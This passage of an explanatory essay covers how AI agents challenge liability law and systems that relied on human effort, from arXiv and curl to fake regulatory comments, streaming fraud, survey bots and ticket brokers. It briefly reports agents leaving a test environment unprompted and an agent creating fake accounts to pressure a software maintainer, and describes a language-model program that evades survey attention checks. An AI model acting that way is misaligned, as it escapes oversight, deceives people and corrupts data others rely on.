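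The usual penalties have little effect on software, which can't be imprisoned. A bad reputation may drive customers away from the developer, but the developer can release the same model under a new name. Gervais and Nay also doubt that punishment after the event would work on an agent that can continue as another copy. Governments therefore look for a human or a company to hold responsible. Florida has gone further than most by suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally in a separate case over harm to ChatGPT users. Its Attorney General accuses him of reckless and wilful conduct. The case includes ten claims, two for negligence and two for product liability among them, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Altman has a reputation and property to lose, but the state will have to connect his own decisions to the harm.

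### Agents that refuse

If punishment afterwards works badly, developers could try to build agents that won't break the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* that agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would have refused to run Coscia's strategy. Older proposals required programmers to translate each law into code, but current models can read a statute and reason about it in ordinary language.

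O'Keefe and colleagues present this as a complement to holding principals liable. They consider it most valuable in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A human official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prosecution. An agent designed only to obey would have neither reason to refuse, so replacing officials with such agents would remove a safeguard that few people recognize.

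The proposal has a legal difficulty, because laws impose duties on persons and an AI agent is not one. O'Keefe compares telling an AI to follow the law to telling a cow to do so. One solution is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. But O'Keefe thinks this comparison will work less well as agents do things no human can, such as talking to hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memories. He would prefer legislatures to give agents actual legal duties but no rights. This would also fix the rule on employers' liability, since an agent with duties could commit a tort for which its principal would have to pay.

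The technical difficulty is greater because an agent may not stay within the limits its developer intended. OpenAI's agents, for example, left their test environment without being told to. If developers had a legal duty to build law-following agents, a court could at least enforce that duty against them.

### Companies without members

All these approaches assume that a human, or a company with human owners, is behind the agent. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that legal systems generally treat AI as an object and trace the effects of objects back to someone who can hold rights and duties. For example, they trace a dog bite back to the dog's owner. A company can also hold rights and duties, so if nobody were behind the company, the tracing would stop there without reaching a human.

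In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that some US company statutes might already let software, in effect, own property and make contracts through a limited liability company. He read the statutes as allowing such a company to continue without any members, the people who own it, and software could then control it. His argument was based on existing statutes and did not depend on any claim that software deserves rights.

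Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, rejected this reading in 2019. The statutes are generally written for companies that have members, and they provide for a company to dissolve when it has none, so Scherer thought courts would not accept a permanently ownerless company controlled by software. Gervais and Nay agree with Bayern at least in part. They write that AI systems can lawfully operate limited liability companies in several states without continuous human oversight. But a court could allow an AI system to operate a company and still require the company to have a human owner. No court appears to have decided the question.

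Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, found the possibility alarming. As Arbel and colleagues summarise his 2018 article, he thought that companies run by algorithms would be useful mostly for crime. He wanted governments to ban them but doubted that bans would work well, since the companies could move to whichever country regulated them least. The threat of prison may deter a person from crime but not an ownerless company, which can lose only its assets.

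Arbel and colleagues think those assets could be useful. They propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. The company could hold money and computing power in its own name, and a court could take them away if it broke the law. An AI that needs these resources to pursue its goals would then have a reason to obey the law and to keep out other AIs that might waste them. This relies on AIs having goals stable enough for penalties to influence their behavior, which Arbel and colleagues support mainly with economic reasoning. If they are wrong, a court could still find the human owners, whereas the victim of an ownerless company would have nobody to sue once its money was gone.

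## Which limits worked because people are slow and effort is costly?

Courts can take years to penalise the person behind an agent, but a website operator or public office that receives a thousand requests overnight needs a faster way to stop them. Some operators limit requests in their software. Many more have relied, often without realising it, on people getting tired of sending them.

### A cap on each account

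A rate limit is a cap on how many requests an account or internet address may make in a given time. Programmers often enforce it with a method called the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds at most b tokens. Every request uses one token, and the software adds r new ones per minute until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the software refuses or delays the request. An account that starts with a full bucket can therefore make at most b + rt requests in t minutes.

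Suppose the burst allowance b is 10 requests and the refill rate r is one per minute. One account can make at most 10 + 60 = 70 requests in an hour, which is generous for a person. But n accounts can make n(b + rt) requests in t minutes, so 1,000 accounts can make 70,000 in an hour. The cap controls the total only if accounts are scarce, as they usually were when a person had to fill in a form for each one. Public comment systems, ticket sales and music royalties depend on the same scarcity.

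### The unwritten limit

A complaints office usually has no such cap, but people still decide whether complaining is worth the trouble. Roughly, someone complains if p × v is greater than c, where p is the chance of success, v is the value of success and c is the cost of the effort. A 10% chance of a $50 refund is worth $5, so few people would spend an hour writing a letter to get it. If an agent can write the letter for 10 cents, even a 1% chance is worth trying, because it is worth 50 cents.

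When complaining takes a lot of effort, the complaints that arrive tend to have good prospects or a lot at stake, which suits the office. But the effort varies between people, so someone who writes easily may send a weak complaint while someone who finds forms difficult gives up on a strong one. When writing becomes easier, the office therefore receives more weak complaints as well as strong ones that people used to abandon, and it can't tell the proportions from the total.

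Answering vulnerability reports has not become cheaper as fast as producing them has. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an estimate from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, which would cost $128,000. The half hour is an assumption by a company that sells security software, but even at one minute per finding, the review would cost about 13 times as much as the scan.

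Public records requests took less work to write than to answer long before AI. A request may be one sentence long, but an official has to search for the files and black out private details. US federal agencies received about 1.5 million requests in the 2024 fiscal year. Most were for immigration files, so AI is unlikely to explain the number. It indicates how much work agencies already had when people were writing the requests.

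### arXiv's two papers a month

Scientists use the free repository arXiv to share papers before journals publish them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people well above it. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, or about 10% a year. They then grew by about 40% a year, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

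On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, with at most three active at a time. According to a summary of the rules by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians, the limit counts rejected papers but not those a co-author submits. arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

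One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it. But a limit of two papers per person seems unlikely to reduce the total much. If nobody exceeded it, at least 21,076 people submitted papers in October, and the cap doesn't affect anyone who submits only one.

The cap may still achieve its main purpose of sharing out moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers. These took up so much moderator time that other authors' papers could be delayed by days or weeks. A better test of the cap is therefore whether those delays get shorter.

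AI can speed up real research by writing code or sorting data, so a rise in the number of papers does not necessarily mean that their quality has fallen. But arXiv also reports an increase in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in authors who split one study into several articles. Both would raise the count without adding much science, and we cannot tell from the count alone how much of the rise comes from them and how much from good work that took less time.

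### More reports, and then better ones

The curl project maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Until the end of January 2026, it paid a bug bounty to people who found security flaws. A bounty makes sense when finding a flaw takes days of skilled work. Once AI could write a plausible report in minutes, the bounty also encouraged people to submit reports they had never checked.

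The share of security reports to curl that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026, in Russian). Stenberg, curl's lead developer, shows one report in which the faulty function, the crash and the test record were all invented. The project ended its bug bounty on 1 February.

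By April the false reports had mostly stopped. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15–16%, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The end of the bounty may have helped, but AI models also improved during those months. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects confirmed the same trend.

Better reports made the maintainers' work harder. Suppose a project used to get 100 reports, of which 5% were correct, and now gets 200, of which 15% are correct. The maintainers have twice as many reports to read and 30 vulnerabilities to deal with instead of 5. Convincing reports also take longer to assess. Finding more vulnerabilities is good for people who use the software, provided the maintainers can keep up.

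The curl project received more than one vulnerability report a day on average in May. That month, *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saying that his wife had raised concerns about his hours. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July. In October it received about ten a day, Stenberg told his mailing list in *Daniel's week* (2026). People advised him to ignore anything written by AI. He answered in *ignore the slop* (2026) that most of these reports were accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability would leave curl's users exposed.

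Even an accurate report can be unimportant. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an email sent in November by a scanning service that Anthropic runs and curl had joined voluntarily. The email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and judged three not to be bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings pointed to a real defect, but only 11% deserved the urgent treatment that projects give to vulnerabilities.

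Reports can also be correct but repeat what is already known. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had welcomed readers' corrections to his books for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that he would not look at any sent after 25 November until he had posted updated lists of known errors. He concluded from a random sample that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones. We would expect this repetition if many readers give the same book to similar models.

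### Cover letters and spelling

Employers have used the effort of applying for a job as evidence of interest. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was handling an average of 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier. AI is only part of the explanation, because people also apply for more jobs when few companies are hiring, and LinkedIn had a quick-application button before chatbots were common.

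There is better evidence that the letters themselves have become less informative. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools spread, employers favoured people whose letters closely matched the job, and those people were more likely to complete the work. Afterwards, a tailored letter no longer predicted whether someone would complete the work. Using a model of the market rather than a count of actual hires, they estimated that without letters as a signal, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

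However, some of the effort of applying for jobs had kept out good workers. Emma van Inwegen, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online platform, giving some of them software that corrected the writing in their résumés. Those jobseekers were 8% more likely to find work, and there was no sign that their employers were less satisfied. Employers can learn little from correct spelling in most jobs, so software that fixes it helps people who had been wrongly rejected. But employers lose useful information when software tailors application letters, because a tailored letter used to show that the applicant had read the advertisement.

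### People whom forms and fees kept out

Economists have sometimes defended tedious procedures by arguing that only people in real need will put up with them. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li tested this in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), using closures of US Social Security offices, whose staff help people apply for disability benefits. After a closure, the number of recipients nearby fell by 16%, with the largest drop among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Because the figure counts recipients rather than applicants, the people deterred would probably have qualified.

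Court fees have had similar effects. In 2013 the British government began charging people up to £1,200 to bring a case to an employment tribunal, where many workers have no lawyer. Even a simple claim for unpaid wages cost £390 if it reached a hearing. Claims fell by about two-thirds. In 2017, in a case brought by the trade union UNISON, the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees because they prevented access to justice. The court noted that a smaller proportion of claims had succeeded since the fees began, so the fees had not mainly deterred hopeless cases. However, a conciliation step introduced in 2014 may also have lowered the success rate by settling strong claims early.

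American prisoners usually sue without a lawyer. In 1996 Congress required even poor prisoners to pay court fees, in instalments, and added other hurdles. The law professor Margo Schlanger found that prisoners' federal lawsuits fell by 43% in five years, while the number of prisoners grew by 23%. She concluded that the law made even sound cases harder to bring and to win.

AI drafting could bring some of these people back to court, and some will arrive with bad documents. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of cases in which a court dealt with material that AI had invented. By the end of 2025 it had more than 500 cases, many involving people without lawyers. Judges clearly have more to check, but the list doesn't show whether courts are getting better or worse claims overall. It includes only errors that somebody caught, and it leaves out people who filed sound claims with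 the same tools.

### Who bears the new limits

A cap doesn't affect a researcher who writes three papers a year. It restricts prolific scientists and whoever submits for a group, although the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to divide submissions among their members. A beginner may also have to wait until the next month after two rejections. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has limited the flow of science to fit the hours its volunteers can spare. That is a fair description, but the volunteers' hours also limited the flow before October, by delaying everyone's papers.

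curl uses a different cap. Each contributor may have only two proposed code changes open at once, with or without AI. A contributor who finishes one can immediately start another, so people who do careful work lose less than they would under a monthly limit. How much they lose depends on how quickly the maintainers review it.

Fees replace the lost effort most directly because they raise c again. They deter people who are short of money, as the tribunal figures suggest, but do little to deter anyone who expects a large gain. A refundable deposit is better targeted because the sender gets money back if the submission is sound. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks and insurers, has charged on roughly this principle since April 2025. Claims companies and other paid representatives get ten free cases a year, then pay £250 per case, or £75 if the customer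 wins. If p is the chance of winning, the expected fee is 250 − 175p pounds, or about £198 at 30% and £110 at 80%. People who complain for themselves still pay nothing, which protects those whom a deposit would exclude but also keeps complaints free when they send them with an agent's help.

Identity checks make it harder to escape a cap by using more accounts. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. This burdens people without professional connections, including capable people outside universities. Identity checks also give penalties more force. Since May, arXiv has threatened a one-year ban for papers containing unchecked AI output, such as a chatbot's leftover question to the author. After the ban, authors must get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed outlet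 before posting it on arXiv, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. The ban matters most to people with careers to protect, and it catches only authors who carelessly leave the evidence in their papers.

Automated triage, in which software sorts submissions before a person sees them, can reduce the receiver's effort too, but it burdens honest people whose cases look unusual. Its savings also depend on how well the software judges. Curl's maintainers reclassified or rejected 40 of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner called vulnerabilities, and Stenberg finds AI weak at judging what matters for security. A sorting program with the same judgement would have left most of the work to the maintainers.

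The curl project has instead tried to spread the work of assessing reports. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that criminals get slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The burden falls partly on curl's users, most of whom have no say in the decision.

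### The cost of looking

Effort also protected privacy, because finding out about someone took time. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for the criminal record of a man whose family company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of the information in such a record is already public somewhere. The US Supreme Court still refused the request, because it saw "a vast difference" between papers scattered among courthouses and police stations and a single computerised summary. It used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people had when their records were scattered.

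Justice Samuel Alito applied similar reasoning to police surveillance in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and tracked its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. Five relied on the physical attachment of the device. Alito, writing for himself and the other three, objected to the length of the tracking. He wrote that in the past the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, so police would rarely have done it.

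In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that secretly following a suspect by car costs $275 an hour, mostly for officers' time. A GPS tracker costs about $10 an hour if police use it for one day and 36 cents an hour if they use it for 28 days. At those rates, the 28 days (672 hours) of tracking in *Jones* would cost $184,800 by car and roughly $240 by GPS. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that a new technique violates reasonable expectations of privacy if it makes tracking at least ten times cheaper.

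The threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Police can reasonably reply that saving money is not an abuse, but cost had limited how many people they could follow, and no legislature had set another limit. The Supreme Court moved closer to Alito's view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires police to get a warrant for a week or more of someone's past phone locations. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that such tracking was "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient".

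These rulings offer little protection against a neighbour or an employer with an AI agent. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and *Reporters Committee* concerned what a government agency must release. If counties have put court records online, an AI agent can do the diligent search that the Court thought hardly anyone would attempt.

It was also unfair when records were difficult to search, since a company could always hire a private investigator and a tenant checking on a landlord usually could not. Easier searching helps the tenant and would have helped the journalists in 1989, but it also helps stalkers. The people running arXiv and curl noticed when submissions stopped taking effort, because they had to deal with the papers and reports. The people running court websites may not notice when an agent looks up one person on a thousand of them, because each site may receive only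 one ordinary request.

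## What happens to systems that count people or pay per person?

Many systems count what arrives without anyone examining each item. A streaming service adds up plays, an advertiser pays for each view, a pollster tallies answers, and a regulator may mention how many people objected to a proposal. They treat each play, view, answer or comment as coming from a separate person, or at least from someone with a person's limited time. That was reasonable when hardly anybody would bother to produce thousands of them.

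When the count is wrong, the loss often falls on a third party. Suppose a streaming service has $1 million in royalties to share out for a month with 200 million plays, or half a cent per play. If a fraudster adds 2 million fake plays, the service divides the same $1 million among 202 million plays. The fraudster collects about $9,900, and a singer with a million genuine plays gets about $4,950 instead of $5,000. The service loses no money, and the singer is unlikely to notice the loss of $50. Similarly, a ticket broker who buys up all the seats at a concert costs the venue nothing but leaves fans without seats.

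### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, repealed its net neutrality rules. These had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC had to invite comments from the public first, and it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press report. They came from three sources:

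- Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal.
- A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping the rules.
- Someone whom investigators could not identify submitted another 1.6 million or so, also in favour of keeping them.

The industry's campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketing, to recruit real supporters by offering rewards such as discounted children's films. Instead, the companies copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that those people had agreed to join. One used details that thieves had stolen and posted online. Law & Crime describes a comment, submitted in the name of Kenneth Langsam, that urged the FCC to repeal the rules. Langsam, a New Yorker, had died seven years earlier.

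The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. Both sides had nearly the same number, and the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had opposed the rules since before he became chairman. American regulators must also consider the arguments in comments rather than count them as votes, so a million copies of one letter should carry little more weight than one. But the total still had political value, because a chairman can quote a large number without reading the comments. The campaign's organisers wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover".

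Three of the lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million, including $3.7 million from Fluent. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that three more companies paid $615,000 under a second set of agreements. According to The Independent, two of those three had each made up responses for 1.5 million consumers. The six companies paid about $5 million in total, not much more than the campaign's budget. The broadband companies paid no penalty, because James found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm directly knew of the fraud.

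Bruce Schneier pointed out in Schneier on Security (2021) that investigators had caught this campaign because it was crude, and warned that AI could produce comments that seemed genuine. A recent case in California shows how hard it can be to find out afterwards whether comments were genuine. In June 2025 the air pollution regulator for the Los Angeles area was considering fees on gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. It usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but more than 20,000 emails opposing the proposal arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises "AI-powered" campaigning. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5.

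The regulator's staff asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written the emails. Five answered, and three said they knew nothing about them, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation. CiviClick denies sending anything without consent or using AI to fabricate messages.

This evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Even if the five were a random sample, three denials would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the emails being unauthorised. Nobody outside the company has established what the AI did, and the board had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. Still, the board had to vote without knowing whether it had heard from 20,000 opponents or far fewer.

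California has since changed some of its laws on public participation. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 1159* (2026) records that the measure became law on 30 September. According to a California State Assembly analysis, words such as "person" and "member of the public" in these laws will not include AI systems. This prevents an agent from claiming a right to speak at a meeting or request records for itself. It does much less to stop an email sent in a real resident's name, because the sender already claims to be a person. California's older bot law may not help either, because it forbids using a bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence an election, not to influence a regulator's vote on furnaces.

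### Michael Smith's listeners

For about seven years, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used programs to play songs he owned and collected the royalties. The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes an October 2017 email in which he worked out his income. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, each running 20 accounts on streaming platforms, for a total of 1,040 streaming accounts. Each could play about 636 songs a day, which made 661,440 plays in all. At half a cent per play, that came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

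An account that plays 636 songs a day has to start a new song every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. Streaming services charge a flat monthly fee, which works because people sleep, go to work and get tired of music. At Smith's rates, each account earned about $95 a month in royalties, when an ordinary subscription cost around $10. Smith could not have profited if the service had divided each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber played, because no account could then earn more than it paid in. SoundCloud began paying some musicians this way in 2021, but most of the industry puts all the money into one pool.

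Smith did not have enough songs. If all 661,440 daily plays had gone to one song, it would have had 241 million in a year, as many as a worldwide hit, which would have looked suspicious for a song nobody had heard of. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in 2019. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue, and then selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

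In 2018 Smith found a supplier, the chief executive of an AI music company, who was soon sending him thousands of songs a week. He eventually had hundreds of thousands. Spread over 200,000 songs, the same number of daily plays comes to about three per song, which is normal for an obscure recording. Checks for a sudden surge on one track therefore missed the plays, which looked suspicious only when someone added them up across all of Smith's songs.

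A distributor told Smith in 2018 that several stores had reported abuse, and a streaming platform reached the same conclusion in March 2019. Smith denied everything and demanded proof. His accounts still generated 80.9 million plays in a single month of 2023, according to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That averages about four times the daily rate in his 2017 email. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that distributes songwriters' royalties, stopped paying him. His representatives insisted that a human had written the songs. Music Business Worldwide quotes the collective as saying that it spotted the fraud early, which may be true of its own payments, but by then Smith had been collecting royalties for years.

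Prosecutors originally alleged that he had obtained more than $10 million. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to give up $8,091,843.64, according to TechSpot's *Man who used 1,000 bots to stream AI songs pleads guilty*. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years.

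*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith's conviction was the first of its kind in the United States. A Danish court had already given a music executive 18 months for a similar fraud, according to CMU (2024). Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme had barely affected any artist. That is probably true of each artist individually, but the $8 million still came from people whose songs had real listeners.

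### How much of the fraud involves AI music

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. It now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). In January the figure was about 60,000. But these tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, and in 2025 Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent. It withholds royalties for plays it identifies as fraudulent.

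AI tracks are far more likely than others to attract fake plays, but most fake plays on Deezer still go to other music. In an earlier announcement, Deezer (2026) put fraud at 8% of all plays on the service in 2025. If AI tracks had 3% of plays and 85% of those were fake, fake plays of AI tracks would make up about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points. So at least two-thirds of the fraud that Deezer detected involved music that was not fully AI-generated.

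Deezer's figures come from examining its own catalogue, but they leave out any fraud it missed. Deezer also licenses its detection software to other companies, so it benefits when people worry about AI music. It has published nothing comparable to Smith's accounts that would show who is behind the fake plays.

### Survey answers from software

Most online surveys pay volunteers a small sum for each completed questionnaire. Some volunteers rush, so researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree" whatever the question. These checks rely on the assumption that careful, consistent answers come from a person who has read the questions.

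Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested that theory in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). He built a program that used a language model to answer surveys as an invented person. It kept to a given age, education and political outlook, and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also got past questions designed to catch software by asking for something easy for a model but hard for a person. The program wrote more simply when the invented person had little schooling.

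Westwood estimated the cost at about five cents per survey, while a human respondent might earn $1.50. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

Those numbers are small because the race was close. Suppose a poll of 1,500 people has one candidate ahead by 720 to 705. Sixteen extra answers for the other candidate would reverse the lead but move the result by only about one percentage point, less than the poll's ordinary sampling error. A careful reader would call the race a tie either way. However, averaging many polls tends to cancel out sampling errors, but not false answers that all favour one candidate.

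The risk to academic experiments may be greater. Westwood found that the program could guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. The researcher would then have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

Westwood measured what such a program can do, not how many are answering surveys now. Many survey researchers also have a better defence than attention checks, because they choose whom to ask. The Pew Research Center invites people at randomly selected postal addresses, so nobody can join its panel repeatedly by filling in a web form. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Pew compared six sources of online interviews and judged 4–7% of respondents to be bogus in surveys that anyone could join, and 1% in panels recruited by post.

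Pew's study appeared before ChatGPT, and many of its bogus respondents seem to have been people who wanted the money and approved of whatever the survey asked about. Attention checks were already weak evidence of a sincere answer before language models could pass them, since 84% of the bogus respondents passed one. In another Pew survey, 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in panel claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

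Recruiting by post establishes that a panel member exists, but not that the member wrote the answers. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 2025) asked participants on the research platform Prolific whether they had used AI to help with questions that needed a written answer. About a third said they had. Prolific checks identity documents, so these were presumably real people with one account each and were counted correctly, but the researchers could not be sure whose opinions they were reading.

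### Tickets

Concert promoters limit how many tickets each customer may buy, usually to give more fans a chance and sometimes to keep prices below what resellers could get. Brokers were using software to get around these limits long before AI agents existed, and in 2016 Congress responded with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. Its central prohibition, which does not mention bots, makes it illegal to get around a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits, or to sell tickets that one knew or should have known were obtained that way.

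The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not use the law until January 2021, when it brought cases against three New York brokers. They accepted penalties totalling more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the full amount. In August 2025, after President Trump had ordered stricter enforcement, the FTC brought its next case, accusing Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, of using thousands of accounts to buy 379,776 tickets in just over a year. The company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per customer.

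That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account, so Ticketmaster's limit could have worked as designed on every account and still failed. Key has argued that people bought its tickets and that the law is about bots. The FTC has a good answer, because the test in the law's wording is whether the broker got around the limit. That test also makes sense as policy, since a fan who misses out is no better off if the broker used people instead of bots.

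A month later, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, partly for allegedly tolerating brokers who exceeded the limits. They cite an internal review that found five brokers controlling 6,345 accounts and holding 246,407 tickets. If the allegations are true, Ticketmaster could profit from counting one broker's accounts as separate customers, because it collects a fee when it first sells a ticket and another when a broker resells it on its site. Live Nation is contesting the case.

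### Advertisements

Advertisers often pay each time a browser loads their advertisement, assuming that a person is looking at the screen. Between 2014 and 2016, a company run by Aleksandr Zhukov rented servers and programmed them to load advertisements as though people were browsing. US prosecutors put the advertisers' losses at more than $7 million. A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

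The security company White Ops, which sold protection against such fraud, had exposed the operation in December 2016 and estimated that it was earning $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate, Zhukov would have made the prosecutors' total in less than three days. Prosecutors count only losses they can prove, so their figure may be too low, but that hardly explains a several-hundredfold difference over two years. White Ops had multiplied typical prices by the number of advertisements it believed the servers could load, without seeing what anyone paid.

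Estimates for the whole market also vary widely. The Association of National Advertisers, working with White Ops, expected fraud to cost advertisers $5.8 billion worldwide in 2019, while Juniper Research, which sells market forecasts, put the cost at $42 billion. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether to include fraud that is caught before payment. The association's report estimated that 20–35% of advertising views involved attempted fraud, but companies detected much of it before anyone paid.

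The security company Imperva estimated that programs generated 51% of web traffic in 2024. This doesn't mean that advertisers waste half their money, because the figure includes search engines indexing pages and shops checking each other's prices, and many of those programs never load an advertisement.

The best independent measurements are much narrower. In *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (2014), Paul Pearce, Vacha Dave and colleagues studied a network of infected home computers that clicked on advertisements. They used records from a major advertising network to compare clicks before and after Microsoft disrupted the operation. They estimated losses of around $100,000 a day, but stressed that it was difficult to extrapolate from their data to the whole operation. There seems to be no comparably careful estimate for the entire market, so any single percentage is suspect,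 particularly one from a company selling a remedy.

AI agents will generate ad views that no person sees, even when nobody intends fraud. If a user sends an agent to compare ten hotels, each hotel page may load several ads while the user is doing something else. The page is real and the agent is acting for a real customer, but the advertiser may have paid to show an ad to a program. Under industry rules, companies are already supposed to filter out known bots before charging advertisers, but an agent running in its user's own browser may be hard to distinguish from the user.

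### Which of these failures needed AI

Most of these frauds did not need AI. The lead generators copied names from their own records, and the ticket brokers used ordinary software, many accounts and, in some cases, paid staff. Zhukov's servers ran code written by programmers. Even Smith's listeners were simple scripts, and typing in the details for new accounts was so much work that he paid people to do it.

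Smith did need AI for the songs, because a service can notice a thousand accounts playing the same track, just as an official can notice ten thousand copies of the same letter. AI removes that repetition cheaply. Westwood's program avoids repetition in survey answers by giving each invented person a different background and way of writing. Human cheats could already pass attention checks, but one person could hardly have kept hundreds of such characters consistent.

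An agent may also invent supporters even if no one planned the deception. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that an agent in one of its tests made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

Checks that don't depend on what someone wrote or played are harder to defeat this way. New York's investigators could ask people whether they had sent a comment, and the answer was equally useful whether a clerk, a script or a language model had written the comment. The California regulator tried the same thing but got five replies, when it needed many more before the vote.

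## What did automated trading do to markets built for human speed?

Software replaced most human traders in stock and futures markets before AI agents existed. Regulators investigated the failures that followed and changed the rules, so these markets provide the best record of what happens when software takes over a system designed for people.

Brokers on a trading floor did several useful things that hardly anyone had written down. A broker with a large holding to sell would sell some of it, watch the price, and wait if buyers became scarce. A clerk who received an order for a million shares from a customer who usually bought a thousand would phone to check. If trading went badly wrong, the exchange's officials knew whom to call.

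People didn't always do these things well. On 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6%, many dealers stopped answering their phones. In 2004 five firms responsible for keeping trading orderly on the New York Stock Exchange floor paid more than $240 million to settle charges that they had put their own trades ahead of customers'. Electronic trading was faster and cheaper, and by 2010 software handled most American share trading.

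### The Flash Crash

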